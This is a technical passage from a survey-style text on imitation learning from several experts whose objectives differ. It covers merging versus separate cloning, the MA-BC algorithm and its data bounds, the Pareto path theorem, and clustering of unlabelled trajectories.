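Merging is easier to justify when the experts' rewards differ only slightly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia assume that there is one true reward and each teacher has a noisy version of it. The reward is a weighted sum of d features of the state and action, such as speed, safety and comfort, each between −1 and 1. The true weights form a vector w* of length at most 1. Teacher i has weights w* + η_i, where the noise η_i is drawn independently from the same distribution for every teacher and is rarely very large. Each teacher acts optimally for their own weights. The learner knows the environment but not the reward, and sees one trajectory from each teacher.

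The learner in this model computes the discounted sum of each feature along every trajectory and looks for a policy whose expected totals match the average over all teachers, rather than copying actions state by state. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship method works this way. Since the return is a weighted sum of these totals, two policies with the same totals earn the same return whatever the true weights are.

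Noothigattu and colleagues first compare this learner with a policy that follows a randomly chosen teacher in each run. With probability 1−δ, their returns differ by at most ε if the trajectories are long enough and the number of teachers is at least

n = 72·d·ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)²).

This formula does not depend on the number of states, but for three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, it still requires about 319,000 teachers, with 45 steps from each. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this number may be high and mention an earlier system built on data from 1.3 million people.

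The other half of the argument is that following a random teacher is nearly optimal. Under the teacher's own weights, the teacher's policy is at least as good as the policy that is optimal under the true weights. Its shortfall under the true weights is therefore at most the amount by which the noise in the teacher's weights changes the comparison between the two policies. Their totals differ by at most 2/(1−γ) on each feature. If there are d features and the noise in each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected loss is at most 2dσ/(1−γ). With three features and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.6 for σ = 0.01 and 6 for σ = 0.1. The largest possible return is about 17, so the guarantee is useful only when the noise is small.

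In two simulated grid worlds with 50 teachers each, a policy that matched the feature totals got almost exactly the same return as one that followed a random teacher. Both returns fell as the teachers diverged. When σ rose from 0.5 to 1, the random-teacher policy's return fell from 14.27 to 9.84 in a sailing task and from 3.93 to 0.39 in a milk-fetching task.

Adding more teachers doesn't remove this loss. Noothigattu and colleagues construct one problem in which the loss grows in proportion to dσ, and another in which no algorithm can do better than following a random teacher. The second problem has one state, three actions and three possible sets of true weights, each of which makes a different action the best. Whichever set is true, exactly a third of the teachers prefer each action. Even infinite data would look the same in all three cases, so any policy the learner chooses will take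 the best action at most a third of the time in at least one of them.

These results are compatible with the failure of merging in the three-action example. If we treat its two objectives as features, the experts' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (1/2, 1/2). Under the average weights, the merged policy earns 1/2 per step and the third action earns 5/6, so the gap is again 1/3. Each expert's weights differ from the average by 1/2, and for differences of that size the argument above only bounds the loss by 2/(1−γ), twice the maximum return. If the differences were below 1/3, both experts would take the third action and the merged data would contain no conflict.

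The two results therefore differ because one assumes that the teachers' rewards are small deviations from a common reward, while Sheebaelhamd and colleagues do not. Their experts may differ widely, and there is no true weighting by which to judge a compromise between them.

A common reward can even let a learner find a compromise that few teachers choose. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this with 500 simulated teachers and three actions. The best action scored 1 on both features, while each of the others scored 2 on one feature and, depending on the test, between −0.01 and −3 on the other. Each teacher used a noisy version of the true weights, and many of these versions favoured one feature, so the best action was often not the most popular. The learner looked for the true weights that best explained how often the teachers chose each action. It identified the best action every time, except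 in the most extreme cases. It had to know the features of every action and the distribution of the noise, and the method works only for problems with a single state.

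## Pooling demonstrations only where the experts agree

Training a separate clone for each expert avoids the damage that merging can do, but makes no use of what the experts have in common. The careful driver's clone may have no data for a set of traffic lights that he never passed, although 19 other drivers all stopped there. According to Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, the only earlier method between these two extremes includes or excludes all of each expert's data, so with two experts it either merges everything or shares nothing. For each state, their own algorithm, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), pools the experts' records unless two experts have acted differently there.

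### How the algorithm builds each clone

MA-BC takes one dataset per expert and returns one policy per expert, so each demonstration must be labelled with the expert who made it. The researchers also describe a version for unlabelled demonstrations. MA-BC first finds the states where at least two experts' recorded actions differ. It then merges all the datasets and deletes every record of those states. Finally, it clones each expert on this shared dataset plus all of that expert's own records, including those of the conflicting states.

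Suppose the fast and the careful driver have left records of four situations between them.

| State | Fast driver's record | Careful driver's record | Fast driver's clone | Careful driver's clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Slip road | Pulls in ahead | Waits | Pulls in ahead | Waits |
| Roundabout | None | Gives way | Gives way | Gives way |
| Amber light | Drives on | None | Drives on | Drives on |

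The drivers' records conflict at the slip road, so each clone learns only from its own driver there. The fast driver has no record at the roundabout, but he would have given way too, so the careful driver's record fills the gap. At the amber light, the careful driver would have braked, but his clone drives on because the shared dataset contains only the fast driver's action there and no record contradicts it yet.

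The mistake arises because MA-BC can only remove conflicts that appear in the data, and the experts may differ in a state where the data don't yet show a conflict. The careful driver's clone keeps making it until his own data include an amber light. His record then conflicts with the fast driver's, so the algorithm removes amber lights from the shared dataset and his clone brakes. A clone trained separately would have needed the same record to learn to brake, and would have guessed until then. With ten possible actions, a random guess would match the careful driver one time in ten, whereas copying the fast driver never would. But the fast driver's action is still a sensible way to drive, and a random guess could run the car off the road.

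The researchers observed this effect in Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine world, where one expert minimised time and the other maximised treasure. With five trajectories from each expert, the time expert's clone copied the treasure expert's actions in many cells. Most of these actions also suited the goal of minimising time, but in four cells they led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trajectories from each expert, the time expert's own data contradicted the copied actions in three of those four cells, and the bias almost vanished.

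### What the Pareto path theorem says about agreement

Pooling helps only if the experts agree in many states. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues motivate this assumption with a theorem about the geometry of Pareto-optimal policies. The returns of all policies, plotted with one axis per objective, fill a convex shape with flat sides, and each corner belongs to at least one deterministic policy. The Pareto-optimal points lie on part of the shape's boundary, and with two objectives they form a chain of straight edges. Two Pareto-optimal policies are neighbours if their returns are the two ends of one edge. Each edge consists of exactly the points that are best under some weighting of the objectives.

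By the Pareto path theorem, if two neighbouring deterministic policies differ in k states, one can turn the first into the second by changing the action in one state at a time while keeping every policy along the way Pareto-optimal.

Both policies are optimal for the weighting that defines the edge. As in the case where merging is harmless, any policy that takes one or the other's action in each state is also optimal for that weighting, so its returns lie on the edge. Moving along the edge improves one objective only by worsening another, and every point off the edge scores lower under this weighting. Every intermediate policy is therefore Pareto-optimal, and the changes can be made in any order.

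Li, Ju and Shroff had proved a result that looks stronger in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024): deterministic neighbours differ in only one state. Their algorithm can therefore trace the whole front by checking, at each corner, only the policies that differ from the current one in a single state. An imitation learner can't do the same, because checking whether a changed policy is still on the front requires the rewards. The result also assumes that no two policies have the same returns. In Deep Sea Treasure, nearly all neighbours differ in one state, but two corners are exceptions because several policies share the same returns there. The path theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it allows neighbours to differ in any number of states.

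So even neighbours may disagree in every state. For example, a driver might face 1,000 junctions, each with one turn that earns 1 for speed and another that earns 1 for safety, where the next junction is random whichever way the driver turns. A driver who cares only about speed and one who cares only about safety disagree at all 1,000 junctions. Yet they are neighbours, because every policy earns the same when speed and safety have equal weights. The theorem guarantees a path of 1,001 Pareto-optimal policies from one driver to the other, but a learner still can't pool any of their data because they never agree.

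Experts further apart on the front are separated by several edges. If two experts are three edges apart and each edge changes ten states, their policies differ in at most 30 states, but with enough edges the changes can again cover every state. The theorem shows that each Pareto-optimal policy has similar ones nearby when the front has more than one corner, but not that the people who supplied the demonstrations follow similar policies. The number of states where they diverge, K, therefore has to be measured.

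### How much data the pooled clones need

The guarantee for MA-BC takes K as given and does not use the path theorem. Its proof extends the argument for one expert, which shows that the average return gap is at most 1/(1−γ)² times the expected share of time the expert spends in states where the clone errs. The experts are again deterministic, and the rewards on each objective lie between 0 and 1.

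For the K diverging states, the researchers assume the worst case, in which the learner makes an error at every state missing from expert l's own N_l records. The calculation for a single expert then applies with K in place of |X|, so these states add at most K/(eN_l) to the expected share of time in error.

In a common state, a record from any expert is enough. Let ν_l(x) be expert l's occupancy of state x, and let

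ν̄(x) = Σ_j N_j ν_j(x) / N

be the occupancy of the pooled data, in which each expert counts in proportion to the number of records he supplied. The state is missing from all the datasets with probability at most e^(−Nν̄(x)), so it adds at most ν_l(x)·e^(−Nν̄(x)). If expert l visited the state exactly as often as the pool does, this would be at most 1/(eN). If he visits it three times as often, the limit is three times as large. The concentrability coefficient C_l is the largest value of ν_l(x)/ν̄(x) over the common states, so together the |X|−K common states add at most C_l(|X|−K)/(eN).

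Adding the two parts gives the main theorem of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues:

average return gap of clone l ≤ C_l(|X|−K) / (e(1−γ)²N) + K / (e(1−γ)²N_l).

The first term shrinks as any expert supplies more data, and the second shrinks only as expert l supplies more. The bound holds for each objective. A policy that beat expert l's clone by more than this bound on every objective would also beat expert l, which is impossible because expert l is Pareto-optimal. The rest of the derivation doesn't use Pareto optimality, so clones of 20 bad drivers would approach those drivers' performance at the same rate.

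A sufficient amount of data for all the experts follows by making each term at most ε/2. With C as the largest of the coefficients C_l, the requirements are

N ≥ 2C|X| / (e(1−γ)²ε) in total, and

N_l ≥ 2K / (e(1−γ)²ε) from each expert.

The running example has 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5. Suppose 20 drivers disagree in K = 50 of the states and use the roads equally, so that C = 1. The first condition requires about 147,000 transitions in total, and the second requires about 7,360 from each driver. Collecting 7,360 from each of the 20 drivers gives about 147,000, which meets both conditions. Cloning each driver separately would require 73,600 transitions per driver, or 1.47 million in total, which is ten times as many.

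Splitting the permitted error into two equal halves is convenient but slightly wasteful. If every expert supplies the same amount, we can add the two terms and solve for the total directly:

N = (C(|X|−K) + LK) / (e(1−γ)²ε).

For the 20 drivers, the direct formula gives 143,000 transitions instead of 147,000. The difference is larger for two drivers with the same 50 diverging states. The two separate conditions would still require 147,000 transitions, as many as two separate clones, whereas the direct formula gives 77,300. The learner needs data for the 950 common states only once, so each further driver adds about 3,700 transitions instead of 73,600, as long as K stays at 50 and C at 1.

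### When one driver's records help another

The assumption C = 1 means that, in the common states, a record from any driver is as useful as one from the driver being imitated. With equal shares, ν̄ is the average of the experts' occupancies, so all the ratios are 1 if the experts' occupancies match in every common state. C can't be lower than 1, because in each state at least one expert's occupancy is at or above the average.

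At the other extreme, only one driver visits some common state. With 20 equal shares, the pooled occupancy there is a twentieth of his own, so C = 20. The first term of the theorem then becomes (|X|−K)/(e(1−γ)²N_l), and the two terms add up to the bound for a separate clone, so the other 19 drivers' data does not improve his guarantee. With unequal shares, the largest possible C is N/N_l.

Most cases lie in between. If the fast driver spends 4% of his time in the overtaking lane and the careful driver 1%, pooling their demonstrations in equal shares gives an occupancy of 2.5%, and the fast driver's occupancy is 1.6 times that. More generally, if in every common state each of two experts spends at least a fraction c of the time the other does, C is at most 1/c.

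C can be large even when the experts disagree in only a few states. Two commuters might be such that they would drive identically everywhere except at the first junction, where one turns north and the other south. If their routes never meet again, neither supplies any records of the roads the other takes after the junction. With equal shares, C is then 2, the highest possible value for two experts.

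Overlap matters most for someone with little data. In the earlier fleet, 19 drivers supplied 100,000 transitions each and the last driver supplied 1,000, which gave no useful guarantee on their own. If he uses the same roads as the others and disagrees with them in at most 50 states, pooling reduces the bound on his gap to about 1.9, out of a maximum return of 10. Nearly all of the remaining bound comes from the states where he disagrees. He would need about 3,800 transitions to lower the bound to 0.5. If nobody else used his roads, he would need 73,600, as before.

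The theorem can overstate how much data is needed when a few states are lopsided, because it applies the largest ratio to every common state. The derivation bounds each state's contribution by its own ratio, so the sum of the ratios over the common states can replace C(|X|−K). Suppose that, for one driver, 940 common states have a ratio of about 1, and the other ten, which are streets near his home that no one else uses, have a ratio of 20. The coefficient C is then 20, and the theorem requires 1.47 million transitions in total for him. But the ratios sum to only about 940 + 10 × 20 = 1,140, which lowers the requirement to about 157,000.

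Averaging over the drivers removes the coefficient. With equal shares, the 20 drivers' ratios in any common state add up to 20, so their average is 1 however little the routes overlap. With K = 50, about 143,000 transitions are therefore always enough to reduce the average gap across the 20 drivers to 0.5. The coefficient matters when the learner has to serve every driver well, including one whose roads the others rarely use.

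### Why no learner can do much better for two experts

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same two terms. Their hard problem starts at a point that leads to three blocks of states. Each of two experts enters a shared block with some probability and otherwise goes to a private block that the other never enters. Each block works like the road, junctions and ditch in the lower bound for one expert, except that the correct action earns a reward on both objectives and always leads to a state in the same block.

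The learner can use both experts' data in the common block but only one expert's data in each private block. Suppose the first expert enters the common block 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. With equal shares, half of all visits to the blocks are to the common one, so the coefficient is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the first expert and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the second. The first expert's clone depends heavily on the common block, and the second expert has done little to fill it with data. Applying the argument about rare junctions to each block shows that, when γ is at least 1/2, the gap for expert l must be of order

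C_l(|X|−K) / ((1−γ)²N) + K / ((1−γ)²N_l),

unless the data are so scarce that this exceeds what the expert could earn in the blocks concerned. Apart from constants, this is the bound for MA-BC. A better algorithm therefore can't remove the coefficient or the separate requirement for each expert in the worst case, at least without interacting with the environment or knowing more about the experts.

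The lower bound holds only for learners that tie each output policy to a particular expert, the condition discussed at the start. It also covers only two experts, and adding more private blocks would not extend it to 20. K counts the diverging states of all the experts together, so each of 20 private blocks would hold only about K/20 states, and the argument would show only that each expert needs data for that many. A requirement of order LK arises more naturally when all the experts pass through the same K diverging states and their actions there are unrelated, because the earlier argument about unrelated experts then applies to those states.

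### Unanimity becomes rare as the number of experts grows

The tenfold saving for 20 drivers depends on K staying at 50. This is plausible if all the disagreements occur in the same places, such as slip roads and amber lights. But a state is common only if every expert chooses the same action there, so a single expert who acts differently makes it a diverging state for everyone.

Suppose each state has a normal action and each driver departs from it in 5% of states, independently of the others. Any two drivers agree in about 90% of states, but the probability that all L drivers take the normal action in a given state is 0.95^L, which is 36% for 20 drivers and 0.6% for 100. The table gives the total number of transitions from the direct formula, with 1,000 states, C = 1 and equal shares.

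| Drivers | Common states | Separate clones | MA-BC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 903 | 147,000 | 80,700 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 774 | 368,000 | 140,000 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 599 | 736,000 | 339,000 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 358 | 1.47 million | 970,000 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6 | 7.36 million | 7.31 million | 1.01 |

The relative saving is greatest with about five drivers. With 20 drivers, it is a third rather than nine tenths, and with 100 it is almost zero, even though each of the 100 drives normally 95% of the time.

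Much of this loss comes from MA-BC's rule for pooling data. When 19 drivers stop at a junction and one doesn't, the algorithm deletes all 20 drivers' records for that junction from the shared dataset. It then guesses at random for any driver with no record of his own there, although he probably belongs to the majority. A learner could instead fall back on the most common action. In this illustration, each driver would then need his own data mainly for the 50 or so states where he departs from the norm, and the total for 20 drivers would again be about 150,000. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues don't analyse such a rule, and it would do badly if the drivers fell into several groups of similar size. But the illustration suggests that the number of states where at least one expert disagrees may be a poor measure of how much a large group has in common.

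Occasional slips also create conflicts. If drivers take a wrong action on 1% of visits, the probability of at least one slip is 18% in 20 records of a common state and 87% in 200. MA-BC can't distinguish such a slip from a real difference in priorities. The harm is limited in busy states, because a state with 200 records will usually appear in each driver's own data as well. It is greater in states that each driver has visited at most once, where pooling would have helped most.

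The theorem avoids this problem by assuming deterministic experts. The researchers argue that labelled experts who vary their actions cause no difficulty either. If a Pareto-optimal expert alternates between two actions in a state, both must be optimal for his own weighting of the objectives, so his clone can take either and remain Pareto-optimal. This argument applies when the expert is indifferent between the actions, but not when one of them is a mistake. The researchers suggest that a bound for experts who vary their actions could be derived from the standard analysis of cloning with the logarithmic loss, but they don't derive it. For people who act inconsistently, 7,360 transitions per driver is therefore an optimistic figure, as 73,600 was for one driver.

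### Experiments in three small worlds

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compared MA-BC with separate clones in the three worlds where the merged clone had failed: Deep Sea Treasure, the Slippery Y-Maze and Resource Gathering. In Resource Gathering, an agent moves around a grid with three objectives: collecting gold, collecting gems and avoiding enemies. Runs began in random places. MA-BC approached the Pareto front with less data than the separate clones in all three worlds, averaged over the same 100 trials.

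The experiments measured how far each policy's returns fell short of the front. Each objective was scaled by its range on the front, and the distance was the largest margin by which some point on the front beat the policy on all the objectives at once. For MA-BC and the separate clones, this distance was averaged over the two experts. This measure is more lenient than the theorem, which compares each clone with its own expert. If demonstrations borrowed from the treasure expert had turned the time expert's clone into a perfect copy of the treasure expert, the clone's distance would have been zero. The experiments are therefore good evidence that MA-BC finds Pareto-optimal policies quickly, but weaker evidence that it reproduces each expert's priorities.

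As the theory predicts, MA-BC had a larger advantage over separate clones when the experts' paths overlapped more. In the hard problem from the lower bound, where the researchers could calculate the coefficient exactly, the advantage grew as the coefficient fell. In Deep Sea Treasure and Resource Gathering, they varied the probability that a run would start in a random place instead of a fixed one. MA-BC gained more when more runs started at random. From a fixed start, the two experts can separate early and then rarely visit the same states.

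The maze is a less clear test of how the saving depends on K. The two experts should differ along both branches as well as at the fork, since each has to turn back when a run starts in the wrong branch, but the researchers describe the fork as the only state where the experts differ. The stem has 20 cells, including the fork, and each branch has ten, so by this count the experts disagree in 21 of 40 cells. Any saving would then come from the other 19, where both experts head for the fork.

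At most two experts supplied data in each of the three worlds, so the results don't show whether the saving would hold with 20 or 100 experts, who would rarely all agree.

### When no two states are exactly alike

In a world with continuous states, two drones practically never occupy exactly the same position at exactly the same speed. If MA-BC were applied literally, it would therefore find no conflicts and merge all the data, which is the opposite of what it is meant to do.

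The continuous version reverses the default, so the learner borrows a record only if there is evidence of agreement. Another expert's record enters expert l's dataset if it lies within a distance δ of one of his own records and the two actions differ by no more than his own action could change over the distance between them. For example, if his steering angle changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, the learner accepts a record from three metres away only when its steering angle is within 6 degrees of his.

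This rule can miss real disagreements. At a distance of three metres, the learner would accept a driver who always steers 5 degrees further to the left, and his records would pull the clone to the left. The rule also loses some of the benefit of pooling, because in the continuous version the learner can only borrow records close to places where the expert has already been. In the discrete version, the fast driver's clone could learn from the careful driver about a roundabout that the fast driver had never visited.

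The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone with four controls and a state of 12 numbers describing its position, orientation and motion. One expert put a weight of 0.75 on accurate position tracking and 0.25 on a more relaxed, energy-saving mode, and the other, the energy-saving expert, did the reverse. The researchers measured how well the learner recovered the energy-saving expert's behavior for different values of δ. A large δ helped a lot when data were scarce, because it brought in many of the other expert's records. With plenty of data, a small δ gave the lowest error. The best value shrank as the dataset grew from N = 40 to N = 100, because extra records then helped less and the wrong ones did more harm.

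Unlike the amber-light mistake, this bias doesn't correct itself as data accumulate. In a discrete world, the expert eventually visits the same state, and its own action replaces the borrowed one. In a continuous world, the borrowed records stay nearby and keep influencing the fit unless δ shrinks. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call the continuous version a heuristic and give no guarantee. They also used each expert's true controller to calculate how quickly that expert's actions can change, a rate a learner would normally have to estimate. Each controller was a linear rule with 48 coefficients, which is far easier to recover than the policy of a person driving through traffic.

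## When the demonstrations do not say which expert produced them

As described so far, MA-BC requires each record to be labelled with its driver. Many datasets lack these labels, for example when the drivers of a fleet share cars and nobody notes who was driving. The learner then has to infer from the behaviour which records come from the same driver. This can be impossible when the records are isolated transitions, however many there are.

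### Two pairs of drivers who leave the same records

Suppose two drivers each supply half the data, and both pass a slip road and an amber light equally often. The table shows two possible pairs of drivers.

| | At the slip road | At the amber light |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, driver 1 | Pulls in ahead | Drives on |
| First pair, driver 2 | Waits | Brakes |
| Second pair, driver 1 | Pulls in ahead | Brakes |
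| Second pair, driver 2 | Waits | Drives on |

With either pair of drivers, the car pulls in ahead in half the slip-road records and drives on in half the amber-light records. A learner given only isolated transitions gets the same frequencies from both pairs, so it can't determine which pair produced them, even with infinite data.

Wrongly guessing which actions came from the same expert can produce a poor policy. Suppose pulling in ahead earns 3 for speed and waiting earns 1 for safety, while driving on at amber earns 1 for speed and braking earns 3 for safety. With the weights used earlier, the fast driver pulls in ahead and drives on, which earns 4 for speed and 0 for safety. The careful driver waits and brakes, which earns 0 for speed and 4 for safety. If the learner pairs the actions the wrong way round, one clone pulls in ahead and brakes, earning 3 on both objectives, and the other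 waits and drives on, earning 1 on both. The second clone does worse than the first on both objectives, even though it copies a real driver at each place.

The mistake does less harm if the two experts are neighbours on the Pareto front. Neither clone would then match either driver, but both clones would still be Pareto-optimal.

If two experts act differently in K states, 2^(K−1) different pairs of policies fit the same frequencies, or about 560 trillion when K = 50. Unequal shares of the data can help if both drivers' visits are divided among the states in the same proportions. A driver who supplies 70% of the data then accounts for the action with 70% of the records in every state where they differ. But when the drivers use the roads differently, the more common action may belong to one driver at the slip road and to the other at the amber light.

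A single trip that passes both places is enough to identify the correct pair, as long as each driver always acts the same way. If the driver pulls in ahead and later drives on at amber, the first pair is correct.

### Linking actions through shared trips

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use such trips in their unlabelled version of MA-BC. As in the labelled version, the algorithm sets aside the records from diverging states, where the data contain conflicting actions, and shares the rest. To sort the records it set aside, it builds a graph with one node for each pair of a diverging state and an action, and joins two nodes if both occur in the same trip. Each connected group of nodes should then contain one expert's actions, and the algorithm trains one clone on each group together with the shared data.

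A single trip does not have to pass through every state where the experts act differently. Suppose one trip shows a driver pulling in ahead and then driving on at amber, and another shows a driver driving on at amber and then overtaking a tractor. In the graph, all three actions then belong to the same driver.

This works with three or more experts only if no two of them take the same action in any diverging state. If two of three drivers pull in ahead at the slip road, they share a node there, and the graph merges them. This is a severe restriction. With ten possible actions, the 20 drivers in the earlier example could not meet it, and where the only choice is to go or wait, at most two drivers can. The researchers describe a way to drop the restriction by using a node for each trip's whole sequence of diverging states and actions. But the learner would then have to find the largest groups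 of mutually compatible trips, a problem with no known fast general method.

The guarantee is the labelled bound from the previous section plus one term for the risk that the graph stays in pieces. Let ν_div be the share of time expert l spends in the diverging states, and p the smallest probability that one sample links two consecutive diverging states in some chosen order. A chain of K−1 links is enough to connect all of an expert's actions. Each link is missing from N independent samples with probability at most (1−p)ᴺ, so the extra term is

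ν_div·(K−1)·(1−p)ᴺ / (1−γ)².

For two drivers with K = 50, γ = 0.9 and 5% of their time in diverging states, about 8,500 samples reduce the extra term to 0.05, a tenth of the permitted gap, if one sample in 1,000 contains any given link. The labelled method already needs about 77,300 transitions for these drivers, so missing labels would add almost nothing to the data needed. The linking requirement would exceed this only if a given link occurred in fewer than about one sample in 9,000. If the samples are isolated transitions, p is zero and the extra term never shrinks, as the example of the two pairs suggests.

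These numbers depend on where the links come from. The theorem assumes that the samples are independent state-action pairs, which can't show a link by themselves, and that a separate mechanism reveals links independently. If the links come from whole trips, the 8,500 would be trips, each with many transitions. The proof also counts a link made by any expert, but the graph joins an expert's actions only through his own trips. So for a driver who makes 1% of the trips, p can be at most 0.01, even if every one of his trips contains the link. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid the dependence on p, and they have no lower bound for unlabelled data.

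Inconsistent drivers are a bigger problem here than in the labelled version. Suppose each trip passes through five states where the two drivers act differently, and at each one the driver has a 1% chance of taking the other's action by mistake. About 49 trips in 1,000 then contain a slip. Each of these trips links one driver's actions to the other's, and a single such trip is enough to merge the two groups.

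### How much a single trip reveals

A learner that allows for inconsistent behaviour has to weigh evidence instead of looking for contradictions. Suppose two drivers differ only at junctions, which make up 5% of their steps. One turns left 90% of the time and the other 10%. A trip of 100 steps passes about five junctions. If the learner already knows both drivers' habits, it can assign the trip to the driver who favours the direction taken at most of those junctions, and it will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. If the drivers instead turn left 60% and 40% of the time, the same rule is wrong for 32% of trips. Reducing that to 0.9% takes about 135 junctions, or 2,700 steps in a single trip.

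More trips of the same length help the learner estimate each driver's habits, but they give no information about who drove any other trip. The learner can identify a trip's driver only as well as the events of that trip allow.

Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, prove a lower bound of this kind. In a Markov chain there are no actions to choose, only probabilities of moving from state to state, but an expert becomes one if each combination of a state and an action counts as a state of the chain. If two experts drive on the same roads and differ only in policy, the measure of difficulty in the bound then becomes, for long trips,

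D = Σ_x ν₁(x)·KL(π₁(·|x), π₂(·|x)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one observed action gives for the first expert over the second. It is 1.76 for the drivers with 90% and 10%, and 0.08 for those with 60% and 40%. Because D weights each state by the occupancy ν₁, even a large difference in a state that nobody visits adds nothing to it. With more than two experts, D is the value for the pair that is hardest to tell apart.

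If the rarest expert makes a fraction f of the trips and each trip has H steps, the share of trips that a reliable method assigns wrongly can't fall below about

(f/(16e))·e^(−2(H−1)D)

as the number of trips grows. The floor falls exponentially with the length of a trip, and it does not depend on the number of trips. To assign every trip correctly, HD has to grow with the logarithm of that number, because with more trips there are more chances of an error. The floor is low when one expert is rare, since the bound counts errors over all trips. If a driver makes 1% of the trips, a method can miss him completely and still be right 99% of the time.

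Some trips pass through only common states and no diverging ones. The learner can't tell who drove on these trips, but it hardly matters, because records of common states can be used for every driver.

### Clustering trajectories by how they unfold

In practice the learner doesn't know the experts' habits beforehand and must estimate them from the same unlabelled trips. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives a method for doing this when each trajectory comes from one of L unknown processes, with a guarantee that holds for a finite amount of data.

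The method first uses two well-separated parts of each trajectory to estimate how likely each next state is after each state and action. These estimates are very noisy when the trajectory is short. But for a given state and action, all the true next-state distributions lie in a space of at most L dimensions, however many states there are, and the method can find this space by combining all the trajectories. Projecting the estimates onto it removes most of the noise. The method then measures the distance between each pair of trajectories, treats pairs below a threshold as coming from the same process, and groups the trajectories with spectral clustering, a standard technique. Finally, it estimates a model of each group and uses these models to classify the trajectories it had set aside.

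Apart from logarithms, the method recovers every label with high probability from a number of trajectories of order

L²|X| / (f²α³Δ⁸),

each with a length of order L^1.5·t_mix/(Δ⁶α³). Here f is again the share of the rarest process, and t_mix is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops mattering. For any two processes, there must be some state and action that both visit at least a fraction α of the time and after which their next-state distributions are at least Δ apart.

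The required trajectory length therefore depends on the mixing time and not directly on the number of states, so fairly short trajectories can be enough. Halving Δ multiplies the number of trajectories needed by 256 and their length by 64. If the L processes have equal shares, f is 1/L and the number of trajectories grows with the fourth power of L, so going from two processes to 20 multiplies it by 10,000. Kausik and colleagues call the dependence on f, α and Δ conservative, so real requirements may be far lower.

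The method was tested on 1,000 trajectories from two versions of an eight-by-eight grid. In the second version, moves were more likely to end in the worst neighbouring cell. The method labelled 96.6% of the trajectories correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for expectation-maximisation from random starting points. Its clustering errors fell sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long, about three times the mixing time.

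Kausik and colleagues gave the two versions of the grid different dynamics but the same behaviour policy, so that differences in behaviour could not make the task easier. This also reflects what the theorem covers. Δ compares what happens after the same action in the same state, so it is zero for two drivers in identical cars on the same roads. The guarantee applies to a driver with a trailer and one without, but as stated it doesn't apply to experts who differ only in policy.

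One way round this is to use the method's optional second distance, which compares how often each state and action occurs. This can pick up differences in policy, and Kausik and colleagues recommend it in practice, but their guarantee does not cover it. The other is to treat each state-action pair as a state, as above. The probability of the next pair then includes the expert's choice of action, so a difference in policy becomes a difference in dynamics. The theorem covers such chains, provided that both experts sometimes reach a diverging state from the same state and action. However, |X| becomes the number of pairs, which is 10,000 instead of 1,000 for the road network with ten actions.

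*Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) directly addresses experts who differ only in policy. It aims to group trajectories from k deterministic policies in one environment by the policy that produced them. The task can also be treated as graph colouring. The learner joins every two trajectories that take different actions in the same state, then gives joined trajectories different colours, with each colour standing for one expert. Finding a colouring is easy with two colours but hard in general with three or more, and the linking method of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues similarly has difficulty with more than two experts.

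Lee and colleagues criticise the method of Kausik and colleagues for other reasons. It needs quantities that a learner rarely knows, such as the separation Δ used to set the threshold, and its theory doesn't give the error rate when trajectories are too short for perfect clustering. Their own algorithm turns each trajectory into a table of transition counts, scaled so that common and rare states are about equally noisy, and clusters these tables. It then reassigns each trajectory once, to the group under which that trajectory is most probable. The learner doesn't need to know how different the processes are. The error is close to the lower bound, but gaps remain in both the error and the required trajectory length.

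### Inferring the rewards and the labels together

Expectation-maximisation (EM) looks for L rewards that together explain the data, whereas grouping trips by behaviour ignores the reasons for that behaviour. EM starts by guessing each reward and the share of trips it accounts for, then calculates how probable each trip is under each reward. If a trip has probability 0.6 under the fast reward and 0.1 under the careful one, and the shares are equal, it belongs to the fast driver with probability 0.86. The algorithm then fits each reward again, counting this trip as 0.86 of a trip for the fast reward and 0.14 for the careful one, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

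EM can settle on a poor solution that no small change improves. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) reduces this risk with a better starting point. It adds up features along each trajectory, such as the distance on each type of road, clusters the trajectories by these totals, and then fits one reward to each cluster. The paper proves that EM will then barely change the assignments if each expert's typical trajectories form a compact group well away from the others and the clustering is mostly right. EM would also change little if it started at a poor local solution, so much of the difficulty lies in meeting these conditions.

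They tested this in 100 random grid worlds, where each agent preferred to travel over one of three types of ground. The learner had 100 demonstrations and knew that there were three intents. The clustering error, which is 0 for perfect groups and about 1 for random ones, averaged 0.03 with the new starting point and 0.13 with a random one. The average loss from planning with the learned rewards was 3.70 with the new starting point and 6.75 with a random one. A learner that had the labels scored 3.65, so in this easy case lacking them barely increased the loss. With many more types of ground, the learner that had the labels did better.

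The good and bad solutions fit the data almost equally well, with average negative log-likelihoods of 19.65 and 20.05, so a high likelihood is weak evidence that EM has found the right rewards. The separation assumption can also fail outside simulations. Snoswell and colleagues found this with taxi routes in Porto, where one version of their starting point no longer saved any time.

### How many experts are there?

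All these methods need the number of experts, L, or some way to choose it. If L is too small, the learner merges at least two experts, and the resulting gap may never shrink, even with more data. If L is too large, the learner may split one driver's trips into two groups. Each clone then has half as many records of the diverging states, which doubles that part of its bound, but more data can make up for this.

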